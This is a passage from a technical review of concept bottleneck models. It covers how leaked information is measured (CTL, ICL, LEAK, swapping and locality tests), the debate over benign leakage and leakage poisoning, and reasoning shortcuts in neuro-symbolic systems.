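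Leakage can also distort the relative size of the weights. In the whitening experiment, "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally, because either is enough to make a digit less than 4. The final layer gave the first a weight of 0.874 and the second a weight of 0.056. Anyone reading those weights would conclude that whether a digit is a 2 hardly affects the model's output. These weights come from one trial, but Mahinpei and colleagues also failed to recover the true importance of the concepts in the three-number task. On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues similarly compared the importance each model gave to the concepts with their importance in a model using the true values. The R², where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one.

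Sometimes the problem is visible in the concept names. When Wang and Paschke asked why a standard model had classified a photograph as a cat, the nine most active concepts included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

Leakage does not always distort the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on the birds with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled scores, which left ample room for leakage, and added a loss term that penalised wrong answers when the named concepts were set to their true values. For each species, he compared the model's five largest weights with those of a model trained independently on the true concepts. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 shared by two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss term, the overlap fell to 2.01. The readable layer has the same form in both versions, so telling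 them apart requires a comparison with a model trained on true concept labels.

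## How is leakage measured, and how much is found?

Papers on CBMs usually report concept accuracy and label accuracy, but neither can reveal leakage. Concept accuracy doesn't depend on the exact scores, and label accuracy tends to rise when leaked information helps with the task, so a leaky model can look better than a clean one.

To demonstrate the problem, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost the same accuracies. They replaced all the concept scores with the true values and measured how far each model then fell short of a label function trained on true concepts from the start. The first task in the table is a version of the three-number task, and the other two use computer-generated pictures of shapes. λ is again the weight that training gives to the concepts.

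| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| Three numbers | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| Flat shapes | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
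| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last pair is the clearest. Both models appear perfect on both accuracies, but one gets only about a third of the labels right when given the true concepts. The logit results are harder to interpret because some of the shortfall could come from the values chosen to represent "true" and "false" in the intervention.

Full intervention is therefore itself a test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat a poor result as proof of leakage in a CBM, but a good result does not rule leakage out. The test also gives only one number for the whole model, so it can't show which concept is responsible.

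### Comparing the scores with the true concepts

To get a finer measure, Parisini and colleagues turn their two definitions of leakage into scores. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is the extra information that the model's score ĉᵢ carries about the label y, compared with the true concept cᵢ, as a share of the label's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Suppose that whether a car should brake has an entropy of one bit. If the true value of "pedestrian present" supplies 0.2 bits about it and the model's score supplies 0.5, the CTL for that concept is 0.3. The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

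ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Averaging over concepts, or over pairs of them, gives a figure for the whole model. One model leaks more than another if both of its averages are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one average is higher and the other is lower, the comparison is undecided. The values for individual concepts indicate which concepts a person can correct with the least risk of side effects.

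The exact probabilities in these formulas are unknown. When scores are continuous and high-dimensional, researchers can only estimate mutual information from a sample. Parisini and colleagues use a method that finds the distance from each example to its third-nearest neighbour, measured on both quantities together, then counts the examples within that distance on each quantity alone. If the quantities are closely related, examples that are close on one are usually close on the other, so the counts stay low. Dividing the ICL by entropies is meant to keep it between 0 and 1, but the entropy of a continuous score depends on its scale and can be negative. The CTL avoids this problem because it divides only by the entropy of the label, which has a fixed number of possible values.

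Both scores were close to zero on every dataset for independently trained models with hard concepts, as they should be, because these models can't leak under Parisini and colleagues' definition. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, uses a small network for every pair of concepts, trained to predict one concept from the other's score. It should also be low for the hard models, but it was about as high as for leaky ones.

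The main evidence for the new scores is that they predict what happens under intervention. Parisini and colleagues trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets, varying λ and the type of score, and correlated each leakage measure with the shortfall under full intervention. Six of the datasets were versions of the three artificial tasks, with weakly or strongly related concepts. The others were the bird photographs and a set of 6,498 skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, where the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

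The CTL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 on the skin lesions to 0.84 on one version of the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 on the birds. It was statistically significant on all eight datasets, though only barely on one. The ICL's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. Parisini and colleagues write that their scores systematically outperform the older measure. Their figures support this for the CTL, but the ICL did slightly worse than the older measure on three datasets. On the skin lesions, the CTL's correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall, so even the CTL is a rough guide there to what happens when a doctor corrects a concept.

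Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to study what causes leakage. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum that was higher for logits than for probabilities. Very high values of λ could increase leakage again.

Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label function was a single layer of weights and the label depended on the concepts in a more complicated way than those weights could express. The perception network then distorts the concept scores to compensate. A simple label function is easier to read, but if it is too simple for the task, its input scores are less likely to match the concepts they are named after.

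The method works less well for concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector (16 numbers in these experiments) instead of a single number. The error in an estimate of mutual information depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting a one-dimensional estimate from a 16-dimensional one would give a misleading result. Parisini and colleagues therefore leave out the comparison with the true concepts and compare the models only with each other. As concept supervision increased, the vectors carried more information about both their own concepts and other concepts.

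Intervention isn't a reliable test for these models either. A correction only selects one of two vectors that the network has computed from the image, and both can carry information about the label. Some models with severe leakage therefore show no shortfall.

### What the scores add once the true concepts are known

The CTL and ICL examine one concept or one pair at a time, and they compare only amounts of information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together and ask how much they reveal about the label to someone who already knows every true concept:

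I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate this, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. Each classifier's average log loss on test data (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label) estimates one of the two entropies. The difference between the two losses is the estimated leakage.

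They tested the measure mainly on artificial data in which they could control the leakage. They computed the concept scores by formula instead of training a perception network. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. Some determined the true concepts, and others directly influenced the concept scores and the label. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimate fell in nearly every configuration.

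How steadily it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable of the three that Makonnen and colleagues tried. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. This happens when the classifier with the extra inputs predicts the test data worse than the one without them. They also report that preliminary results on jointly trained CBMs were as expected, but they leave real-world datasets to future work.

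This measure and the CTL can disagree in either direction. If the true concepts determine the label completely, H(y | c) is zero and the scores can't add any information about the label. This is true of the 3D shapes in the first table, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be zero even for the model that fell short by 67.4 points.

For the opposite case, suppose a "red light" score ignores traffic lights and tracks the brake lights of the car ahead, which are equally informative about when to brake. The CTL would be zero because the amounts of information match. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues would be positive as long as the brake lights add information about when to brake beyond what the true concepts provide.

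### Starting with the least relevant concepts

The parity experiment revealed leakage because somebody had chosen concepts that were useless for the task. Most datasets have no obvious set of useless concepts. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, solve this problem by ranking the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Their score, LEAK, works as follows:

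1. Take the ℓ concepts that correlate least with the label, starting with ℓ = 1.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of these concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for them.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. F1 is a measure of prediction quality that runs from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat with one more concept until all k are included, then average the differences, counting negative ones as zero.

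Dividing the result by the room for improvement, which is one minus the average F1 from the true concepts, gives a score between 0 and 1. The least relevant concepts should predict the label poorly. If the model's scores for them predict it well, those scores must contain information that came from somewhere else.

Debole and colleagues checked LEAK on simulated data with 16 concepts, four of which determined the label. Random concept scores gave a LEAK of 0.02, and true concepts with added noise gave 0.001. When they mixed the label into the concept scores, LEAK rose from 0.58 to 0.96 as they reduced the noise. Concept scores that blended the concepts with one another gave about 0.6.

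The method can underestimate leakage in two ways. A linear classifier can miss information that a more flexible label function could use. Also, a model that predicts the label badly will rarely beat the true concepts, so it gets a low LEAK even if its scores carry unrelated information.

### Concept labels from foundation models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer CBMs get their labels from foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that people adapt to many tasks. Debole and colleagues examined three of these models: CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase; Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in an image; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. They used the same human-written list of concepts for every model to compare the machine labels with human ones.

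The quality of the machine labels varied greatly. On the bird photographs, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were present, and it found 90% of those that people had marked. On computer-generated shapes, its figures were 18% and 64%, and LLaVA scored only 13% on both measures. Debole and colleagues suspect that the generated images are too different from the pictures these systems were trained on. On photographs of celebrities, LLaVA did best, with 69% and 67%.

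They then trained CBMs on the labels. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object among the shapes, to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 attributes, and to identify the bird species. Each table cell gives the F1 for the label, followed by LEAK.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.02 |
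| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |

Among published methods, LaBo passes CLIP's similarities directly to the label function, while Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM train a concept layer on the machine labels.

A model can therefore predict labels well from poor concepts. On the shapes, Label-free CBM predicted labels nearly as well as the model trained on human labels, but its average concept AUC was 0.31, against 0.99 for that model. Many of the reported concept AUCs are well below the chance level of 0.5, which is strange, so they are safer for comparing models than as absolute values.

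Machine labels reduced concept quality on all three datasets but did not always increase leakage. On the celebrity dataset, every model leaked substantially, including the one with human labels, where "big lips" and "bald" contributed most. The highest leakage value, 0.99 for LLaVA, is puzzling because, by the definition of LEAK, it implies that subsets of the model's scores predicted gender with an average F1 of at least 0.99, while the model reached only 0.95 using all its scores.

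On the birds dataset, the models with machine labels had lower LEAK scores than the one with human labels. LEAK and label F1 had a rank correlation of 0.97 on this dataset, so the lower scores may partly reflect weak predictions rather than less leakage. Debole and colleagues conclude that foundation models can't yet replace expert annotators, but they found no direct correlation between worse annotations and more leakage.

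### Swapping the perception networks

If "black wing" means the same thing in two models, the label function of one should work with the perception network of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* by training several CBMs independently on the same list of concepts and then swapping their parts.

They first trained five joint models on the birds with λ = 1. On average, the models identified 70.7% of the species correctly with their own parts and 70.2% after a swap. The rounded concept predictions matched the true labels 95.7% of the time.

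They also scrambled which concept score went to which input of the label function. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 species, so the label functions were not simply counting the concepts present.

Reducing the weight of the concepts gave a very different result on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, a task with ten concepts and five classes.

| λ | Accuracy with own parts | Accuracy after a swap | Agreement with true concepts |
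|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With little concept supervision, each model learned its own code, labeled with the names of the concepts. The label function worked with the code from the network it had trained with, but performed only slightly better than chance with another network's code. Results for individual pairs varied widely because some codes happened to match.

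Perception networks can also disagree about individual images even when the average loss is small. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five networks gave "grey leg" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, another dark species, and the disagreement about the legs accounted for a considerable share of the uncertainty in its prediction.

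Swapping needs no true concept labels beyond those used in training, but it can only find codes that differ between models. If two networks learn the same wrong cue from the same data, such as using a crow's outline to predict black legs, swapping them does not lower accuracy. The good result on the birds therefore shows only that the networks agree with one another, not that they detect the named properties.

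### Changing the rest of the image

Locality tests can find wrong cues that several networks share. If a score for "red light" depends only on the traffic light, it should stay the same when somebody repaints a nearby shop. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues use three metrics, each based on a different way of altering features that should be irrelevant to a concept. They find that many concept-based models fail these tests because perception networks can't always separate one concept from another.

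These tests require someone to specify which part of the input belongs to each concept. That is easy for leg colour but hard for a bird's overall size or the blurriness of a photograph. An altered image may also look unlike anything in the training data, so the score might change because the image is unusual.

Passing a locality test doesn't rule out leakage either. A "red light" score could depend only on the pixels of the traffic light and still encode their brightness, which the label function could use to distinguish day from night.

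The tests compare as follows:

| Test | What it needs | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Full intervention | True concept labels | Shortfalls of 0 to 67 points in models with matching accuracies |
| CTL and ICL | True concept labels and an estimator of mutual information | Correlations with the shortfall of 0.49 to 0.84 (CTL) and 0.41 to 0.86 (ICL) |
| Information added to the true concepts | True concept labels and two extra classifiers | Follows planted leakage in artificial data |
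| LEAK | True concept labels and a series of linear classifiers | 0.10 to 0.41 with human concept labels, 0.01 to 0.99 with machine labels |
| Swapping | A second model trained on the same concepts | A loss of 0.5 points on birds, 79 on shapes with weak supervision |
| Locality | The region of the image that belongs to each concept | Many models respond to irrelevant changes |

For the bird photographs, the evidence of leakage depends on the test. Swapping parts had almost no effect and LEAK was at most 0.10, but Margeloiu and colleagues' saliency maps suggested that some scores depend on the wrong parts of the bird. These findings are compatible because a score can depend on the wrong part of the bird without much effect on LEAK or the swaps. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's experiments, the label functions identified more than 98% of the species when given the true concepts, so a score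 could add very little information about the species.

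## Is leakage always harmful?

Researchers who measure leakage usually treat it as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is often a mistake, because a model that leaks nothing may be too inaccurate to be worth using. Whether he is right depends on what people want from the named concepts. Some want only an accurate model, some want one that an expert can correct, and some want to know why the model gave a particular answer.

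### The cost of missing concepts

The argument that leakage can help starts from incomplete sets of concepts. A car whose model has no concept for a police officer with a raised hand will get some stops wrong unless that information leaks in through the scores for other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks most real datasets have gaps like this. Even CBMs whose concepts come from language models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests their concepts are incomplete too. He also cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

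Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, had already measured how much missing concepts reduce accuracy. They trained models to recognise 200 bird species, first with the usual 112 concepts and then with 22 of them. They did the same for 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts and then with nine, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The table gives the share of test images that each model classified correctly.

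| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM with probabilities | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

Losing concepts hardly affected the concept embedding model, whose vectors leave plenty of room for leakage. The simpler CBM lost 14.5 points on the birds and 11.2 on the animals.

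### A definition of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga does not defend all leakage. He splits the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The right-hand side is the information the input x adds about the label y once we know the true concepts c. It is zero if the concepts are complete. Otherwise, the remainders together (R) must carry nearly all of it. In the driving example, they must carry whatever the image shows about the police officer.

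The second condition is localization:

I(y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of all the other concepts, and c₋ᵢ for their true values. The changeable part for "red light" must add roughly as much information about the label as the true value of "red light" would. This condition fails if the remainder holds a second copy of that information. An engineer could then set "red light" to 0 and find that the car still brakes, because the label function uses the copy.

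The cancer example from Parisini and colleagues fails the first condition because correcting the tumour grade also erases the hint that the cancer has spread. The hint would remain if it were held in a separate, unnamed score.

Neither condition restricts what the remainder may contain. If drivers in the training data braked more often near red shop signs, the signs help to predict the label, so sufficiency favours a remainder that encodes them. Leaked information therefore counts as "benign" if it is useful on the training distribution and does not interfere with interventions, even if it is not a good reason for the decision.

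### Filling in the true concepts during training

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint loss. For each training example, the model makes two predictions. The first uses all its scores as they are. For the second, the training procedure replaces every named concept score with its true value, leaves the unnamed scores alone, and runs the label function again. The new term is the label loss of that second prediction:

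L_int = average of −log P(y | true named concepts, unnamed scores)

The weight λ_int sets how much the new term counts. Adding the term to a concept embedding model lengthened training by only about 10%.

A short proof connects this term to sufficiency. If the label function is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, the lowest value L_int can reach for a given perception network is H(y | c, R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the remainders are known. This equals H(y | c) − I(y; R | c). Since H(y | c) depends only on the data, training can lower this minimum only by raising I(y; R | c), which is the information that sufficiency requires.

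The proof assumes that an intervention replaces the concept part exactly and leaves the remainder unchanged. It does not address whether the remainder also contains a copy of the concept. For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on a hypothesis about training. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and once the label function has learned to read the true concept from a certain position, the simplest solution is for the perception network to put its own prediction of the concept there too.

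He has some evidence for this. He trained an otherwise ordinary network on the birds without a concept loss, but applied L_int to 22 of its internal units as if they were concept scores. The units came to predict the corresponding concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, well below the 94% or so that models with concept supervision reach on the same task. Correcting the units also improved the network's accuracy.

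### The bird experiment

The main test uses the model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed scores, whose largest weights closely resembled those of a model trained on true concepts. The named concepts describe the bill's shape, length and colour, the head and tail patterns, the breast colour and the wing shape, but not the wing colour or the bird's size. Espinosa Zarlenga compared this model with a minimal-leakage baseline, an independently trained CBM with the same 22 concepts and no unnamed scores.

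The leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds correctly and the baseline 47.61%. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.65% and 93.90%. The close match between their largest weights, which depended on L_int, held for lists longer and shorter than the top five as well. By the measures that papers on CBMs normally report, the leaky model is as good as the baseline or much better.

He found the same broad pattern on four other tasks, including the animals with nine concepts and a collection of scenes in 717 classes. The scene collection had only about 20 images per class, so he switched off 75% of the model's unnamed scores at random during training to stop it from using them to memorise the images.

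Missing concepts may not explain all of the 25.7-point gain on the birds. Parisini and colleagues trained a small network on the true values of 22 bird concepts, and it identified the species with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the leaky model. If the baseline could recognise its 22 concepts perfectly, it might beat the leaky model without any leakage. The comparison is rough because the baseline has only a single layer of weights, which may not be able to use the true concepts as well as the small network did. Still, much of the baseline's shortfall probably comes from mistakes in its concept scores, which do more damage when there are few other concepts to compensate for them. Recognising the concepts more accurately would recover some of the lost accuracy, as long as the photographs show the relevant properties.

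### Correction by an expert

Evidence is mixed on the common criticism that leakage makes interventions unreliable. The effect seems to depend on where the leaked information is stored. In the models from Parisini and colleagues that lost up to 67 points under full intervention, each concept was a single number, so correcting it overwrote any other information it carried. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that joint models reading logits became less accurate on the incomplete bird and animal tasks as the researchers corrected more concepts.

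Correcting a concept leaves the unnamed scores unchanged, but that alone doesn't make corrections useful. On the 22-concept bird task, the model with 500 unnamed scores did not benefit from interventions when Espinosa Zarlenga trained it without L_int. The label function could predict the label from the unnamed scores, so training did little to make it respond to the named ones. With L_int, the model's accuracy rose as he corrected concepts, and after several corrections it exceeded the baseline's accuracy with all 22 corrected. When he gave the models the full set of 112 concepts, all the leaky designs responded to corrections even without L_int, though some only weakly. Leakage by itself therefore doesn't prevent useful interventions, at least on test images that resemble the training images.

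Espinosa Zarlenga treats a good response to interventions as a sign that the model uses its concepts correctly. Parisini and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, at least for concept embedding models. In these models, correcting a concept selects one of its two vectors. Training makes such corrections at random, so the network can learn to put better clues about the label into whichever vector matches the truth. When an expert later corrects "black wing", part of the improvement in accuracy comes from selecting the vector with the better clues rather than from what the wing's colour implies about the species.

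Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on two of their five datasets, the birds and the three-number task, mostly in models trained with strong concept supervision and frequent interventions. The model with 500 unnamed scores has no paired vectors, so it can't leak in exactly this way.

### Leakage poisoning

An expert's help matters most when inputs differ from the model's training data. A radiologist may be able to read a noisy X-ray that the network misclassifies, and can then supply the correct concepts by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by randomly turning up to 10% of the pixel values in each test image black or white (salt-and-pepper noise).

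A simple CBM with probabilities did as well on noisy images as on clean ones once the researchers had corrected all its concepts. Each correction sets a score to 0 or 1, so once all are corrected, nothing in the bottleneck depends on the image. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy images even when every concept was correct, because its vectors still came from the noisy image and the label function had not been trained on vectors like them. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. In the driving example, training on clear days might have made the unnamed scores signal a police officer. In fog, those scores could take strange values, and the car could brake on an empty road even after an engineer had set "pedestrian present" and "red light" to 0.

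The researchers propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After an expert corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those corrected values alone. A model that falls below this minimum would be more accurate if it ignored the image. Among the designs they tested that stay accurate when the concepts are incomplete, only their new model, MixCEM, usually scored near or above the minimum.

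MixCEM gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors and adds information from the image to them. It adds less when the network is less certain about the concept, because uncertainty is often a sign of an unfamiliar input. On noisy images from the nine-concept animal task, its accuracy under intervention was up to about 48% better than that of the concept embedding model. But on the 22-concept bird task, noise in just 5% of the pixels still cut MixCEM's accuracy before any correction from 74.5% to 29.7%, and the concept embedding model's from 74.4% to 24.1%. Corrections did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images, and an expert can't correct a concept that noise has made unrecognisable.

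These results weaken the case for benign leakage more than Espinosa Zarlenga's later paper suggests. He notes that L_int resembles a term in MixCEM's loss, which also computes the label error with the true concepts filled in. But MixCEM's term leaves out the information from the image, so the model has to learn to predict the label without it, whereas L_int keeps that information and rewards the model for relying on it. L_int does not train the label function to handle wrong unnamed scores, so a model could satisfy his definition and still suffer from leakage poisoning. He accepts that concerns about distribution shift and spurious cues are legitimate and says he does not try to refute them, partly because such cues affect all neural networks.

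### An account of the decision

The bird experiment is least convincing as evidence about explanation. On average, the leaky model is right and the baseline is wrong on at least 25.7% of the test photographs. The two models recognise the named concepts about equally well and give them similar weights, so most of that difference must come from the 500 unnamed scores. A person reading the model can't tell what any of those scores means.

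The overlap among the largest weights does not show how much the unnamed scores matter. Suppose five named concepts have a weight of 1 each and 500 unnamed scores have a weight of 0.05 each. If every score is 1, the named concepts contribute 5 to the total and the unnamed scores contribute 25. If the signs of the small weights are random, they mostly cancel, and the unnamed scores typically contribute about 1.1 in either direction. The five largest weights are the same in both cases. The unnamed scores in this model are also unbounded, while the named ones lie between 0 and 1, so even a small weight on an unnamed score can have a large effect. A more direct test would replace the unnamed scores with their averages and count how many answers change.

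Espinosa Zarlenga gives two replies. The first is that partial explanations are still useful. Experts also explain their reasoning partially, often with the same concepts, and a reader who is told that a striped breast counted towards a species learns something true about the model. The high overlap supports this reply because it rules out the extreme case in which the label function does not use the named concepts.

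His other reply is that a model without leakage can't explain what lies outside its concepts either. If wing colour distinguishes two species and the model has no concept for it, inspecting the model won't reveal that. He concludes that a model without leakage explains its outputs no better than one with leakage, and is much less accurate.

This second reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining how a model's scores led to its answer. Neither model provides a full explanation of the first, but the baseline provides one of the second, because its answer is a weighted sum of 22 named numbers that anyone can recompute. When it confuses two species that differ only in wing colour, a reader can see that its concepts don't distinguish them. The leaky model may classify the same bird correctly, but the reader can't find out how. The baseline's advantage is limited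 because its perception network is just as opaque, and a complete account of a model that is wrong more than half the time may not be very useful.

Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics rarely define interpretability, so nobody can test their claim that leakage reduces it. This is a fair complaint about much of the literature, but testable definitions are possible. One such definition is how often a person who sees only the named scores and their weights can predict the model's answer. For the baseline, the person can always do so by working through the arithmetic. How often they could do so for the leaky model is not known, but the gap in accuracy suggests that they would often be wrong.

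Concept embedding models would do even worse on the same test. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changes these models' accuracy on the birds, which suggests that the concepts contribute little to the answers. They warn that unnamed channels can likewise turn a concept model into an ordinary network with labels attached. Their advice is nearly the opposite of Espinosa Zarlenga's. If even a flexible classifier can't predict the label from the true concepts, and no further concept labels are available, they would conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. They allow that some leakage may be acceptable, depending on the use, when the model relies mainly on its concepts.

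Espinosa Zarlenga's choice is easy to defend for an app that names birds, because the user mostly wants the right species and loses little if the explanation is incomplete. A hospital that wants doctors to correct a model's findings would also need to test those corrections on poor-quality scans, where leaked information can do the most damage. If a patient is entitled to the reasons for a treatment recommendation, a list of named findings is misleading whenever unnamed scores could have changed that recommendation.

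## Can the rules be right while the predicates mean the wrong thing?

A leaky score usually still tracks the concept it is named after, because the model learned from examples with concept labels. DeepProbLog and similar systems often train on final answers alone, and a network can then get every concept wrong while the rules, which are correct, keep giving correct answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define it as a situation in which a system predicts labels accurately and in line with its rules, but grounds the concepts incorrectly. The grounding of a concept is the link between its symbol and what the symbol stands for in the input. (Logic programmers also use "grounding" for filling in the variables of a program, which is a separate matter.)

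### Two wrong groundings that work

Suppose the training data for the addition program contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network should learn to read all four digits correctly, but it could also learn to read a 4 as 3, a 5 as 6, a 3 as 1 and a 2 as 4. The first sum then becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second 1 + 4 = 5, so the program gets both answers right even though the network misreads every digit.

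This is one of 59 wrong groundings that fit both sums. Any two readings that add up to 9 satisfy the first sum, which gives 10 possibilities, and any two that add up to 5 satisfy the second, which gives 6, so 60 groundings are possible in total. A third training example, 2 + 4 = 6, reduces the 60 to 6. A fourth, 2 + 2 = 4, leaves only the correct one, because it forces the network to read a 2 as 2, and the other sums then determine the rest.

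The driving rule, which stops the car for a pedestrian or a red light, has the same weakness. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so it always gives the right decision even if the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation will cite a red light that isn't there.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. Suppose the new rule is to go unless a pedestrian is in the road.

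| What is in the road | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stops | stop | **go** |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stops | go | **stop** |
| Both | Both | stops | stop | stop |
| Neither | Neither | goes | go | go |

The third column is correct in every row, so no amount of testing on the original task would have warned the engineers.

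### From true concepts to learned ones

The theory of reasoning shortcuts describes how a network maps true concepts, rather than pixels, to learned concepts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let c be the combination the network predicts. The map α takes each g to the network's average output over all inputs whose true concepts are g. If the network predicts the same c with certainty for all of those inputs, α maps g to that single c. The correct grounding is the identity map, α(g) = g.

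The rules are a second map, β, from concept combinations to labels. The system answers correctly on the training data when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The identity map satisfies this condition, and any other map that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut. The condition depends only on labels, so if β is not injective, meaning that it gives the same label to two different combinations, the network can report one in place of the other without affecting any answer.

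More data does not help, because a million further photographs of pedestrians would all carry the label "stop", which is as compatible with "red light" as with "pedestrian". A shortcut that always yields the right label gives that label a probability P of 1. DeepProbLog's loss, −log P, is then zero, as it is for the correct grounding, so no gradient pushes the network away from the shortcut during training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a concept distribution that fits the training labels as well as any other but doesn't match the true concepts. This definition excludes ordinary recognition errors, which worsen the fit and which more or better training can in principle remove.

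The theory also covers a second way α can go wrong, in which the network learns the correct concepts for every combination in the training data but misreads combinations it has never seen. If pedestrians and red lights never appeared together in training, the condition above does not constrain what the network reports when they do.

### Counting the groundings that fit

The counting theorem of Marconato and colleagues turns the condition into a number. It assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the input without ambiguity and that the rules assign exactly one label to each combination. For groundings that send each g to a single c, the theorem states:

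number that fit = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

The sum runs over all the maps the network can learn, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The identity is one of the maps that fit, so the number of shortcuts is the total minus one.

The total depends on four things. The rules supply β, and the data determine which combinations g the condition covers. The network's architecture limits the maps α in the sum. In the training objective, any further loss term can exclude maps that fit the labels.

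A shorter formula applies if the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any map. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive it as follows. Let n_y be the number of concept combinations that lead to label y. Each of those n_y combinations can go to any of the same n_y combinations without changing the label, which allows n_y multiplied by itself n_y times. Choices for different labels are independent, so the numbers multiply:

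number that fit = Π_y n_y^(n_y)

In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go". The formula gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 groundings that fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The total falls to one only if every label has exactly one combination, which the three researchers note is seldom the case.

For digit addition with a network that reads both images together, the total is about 5 × 10⁷⁸. For example, ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9, and these pairs alone contribute a factor of 10¹⁰.

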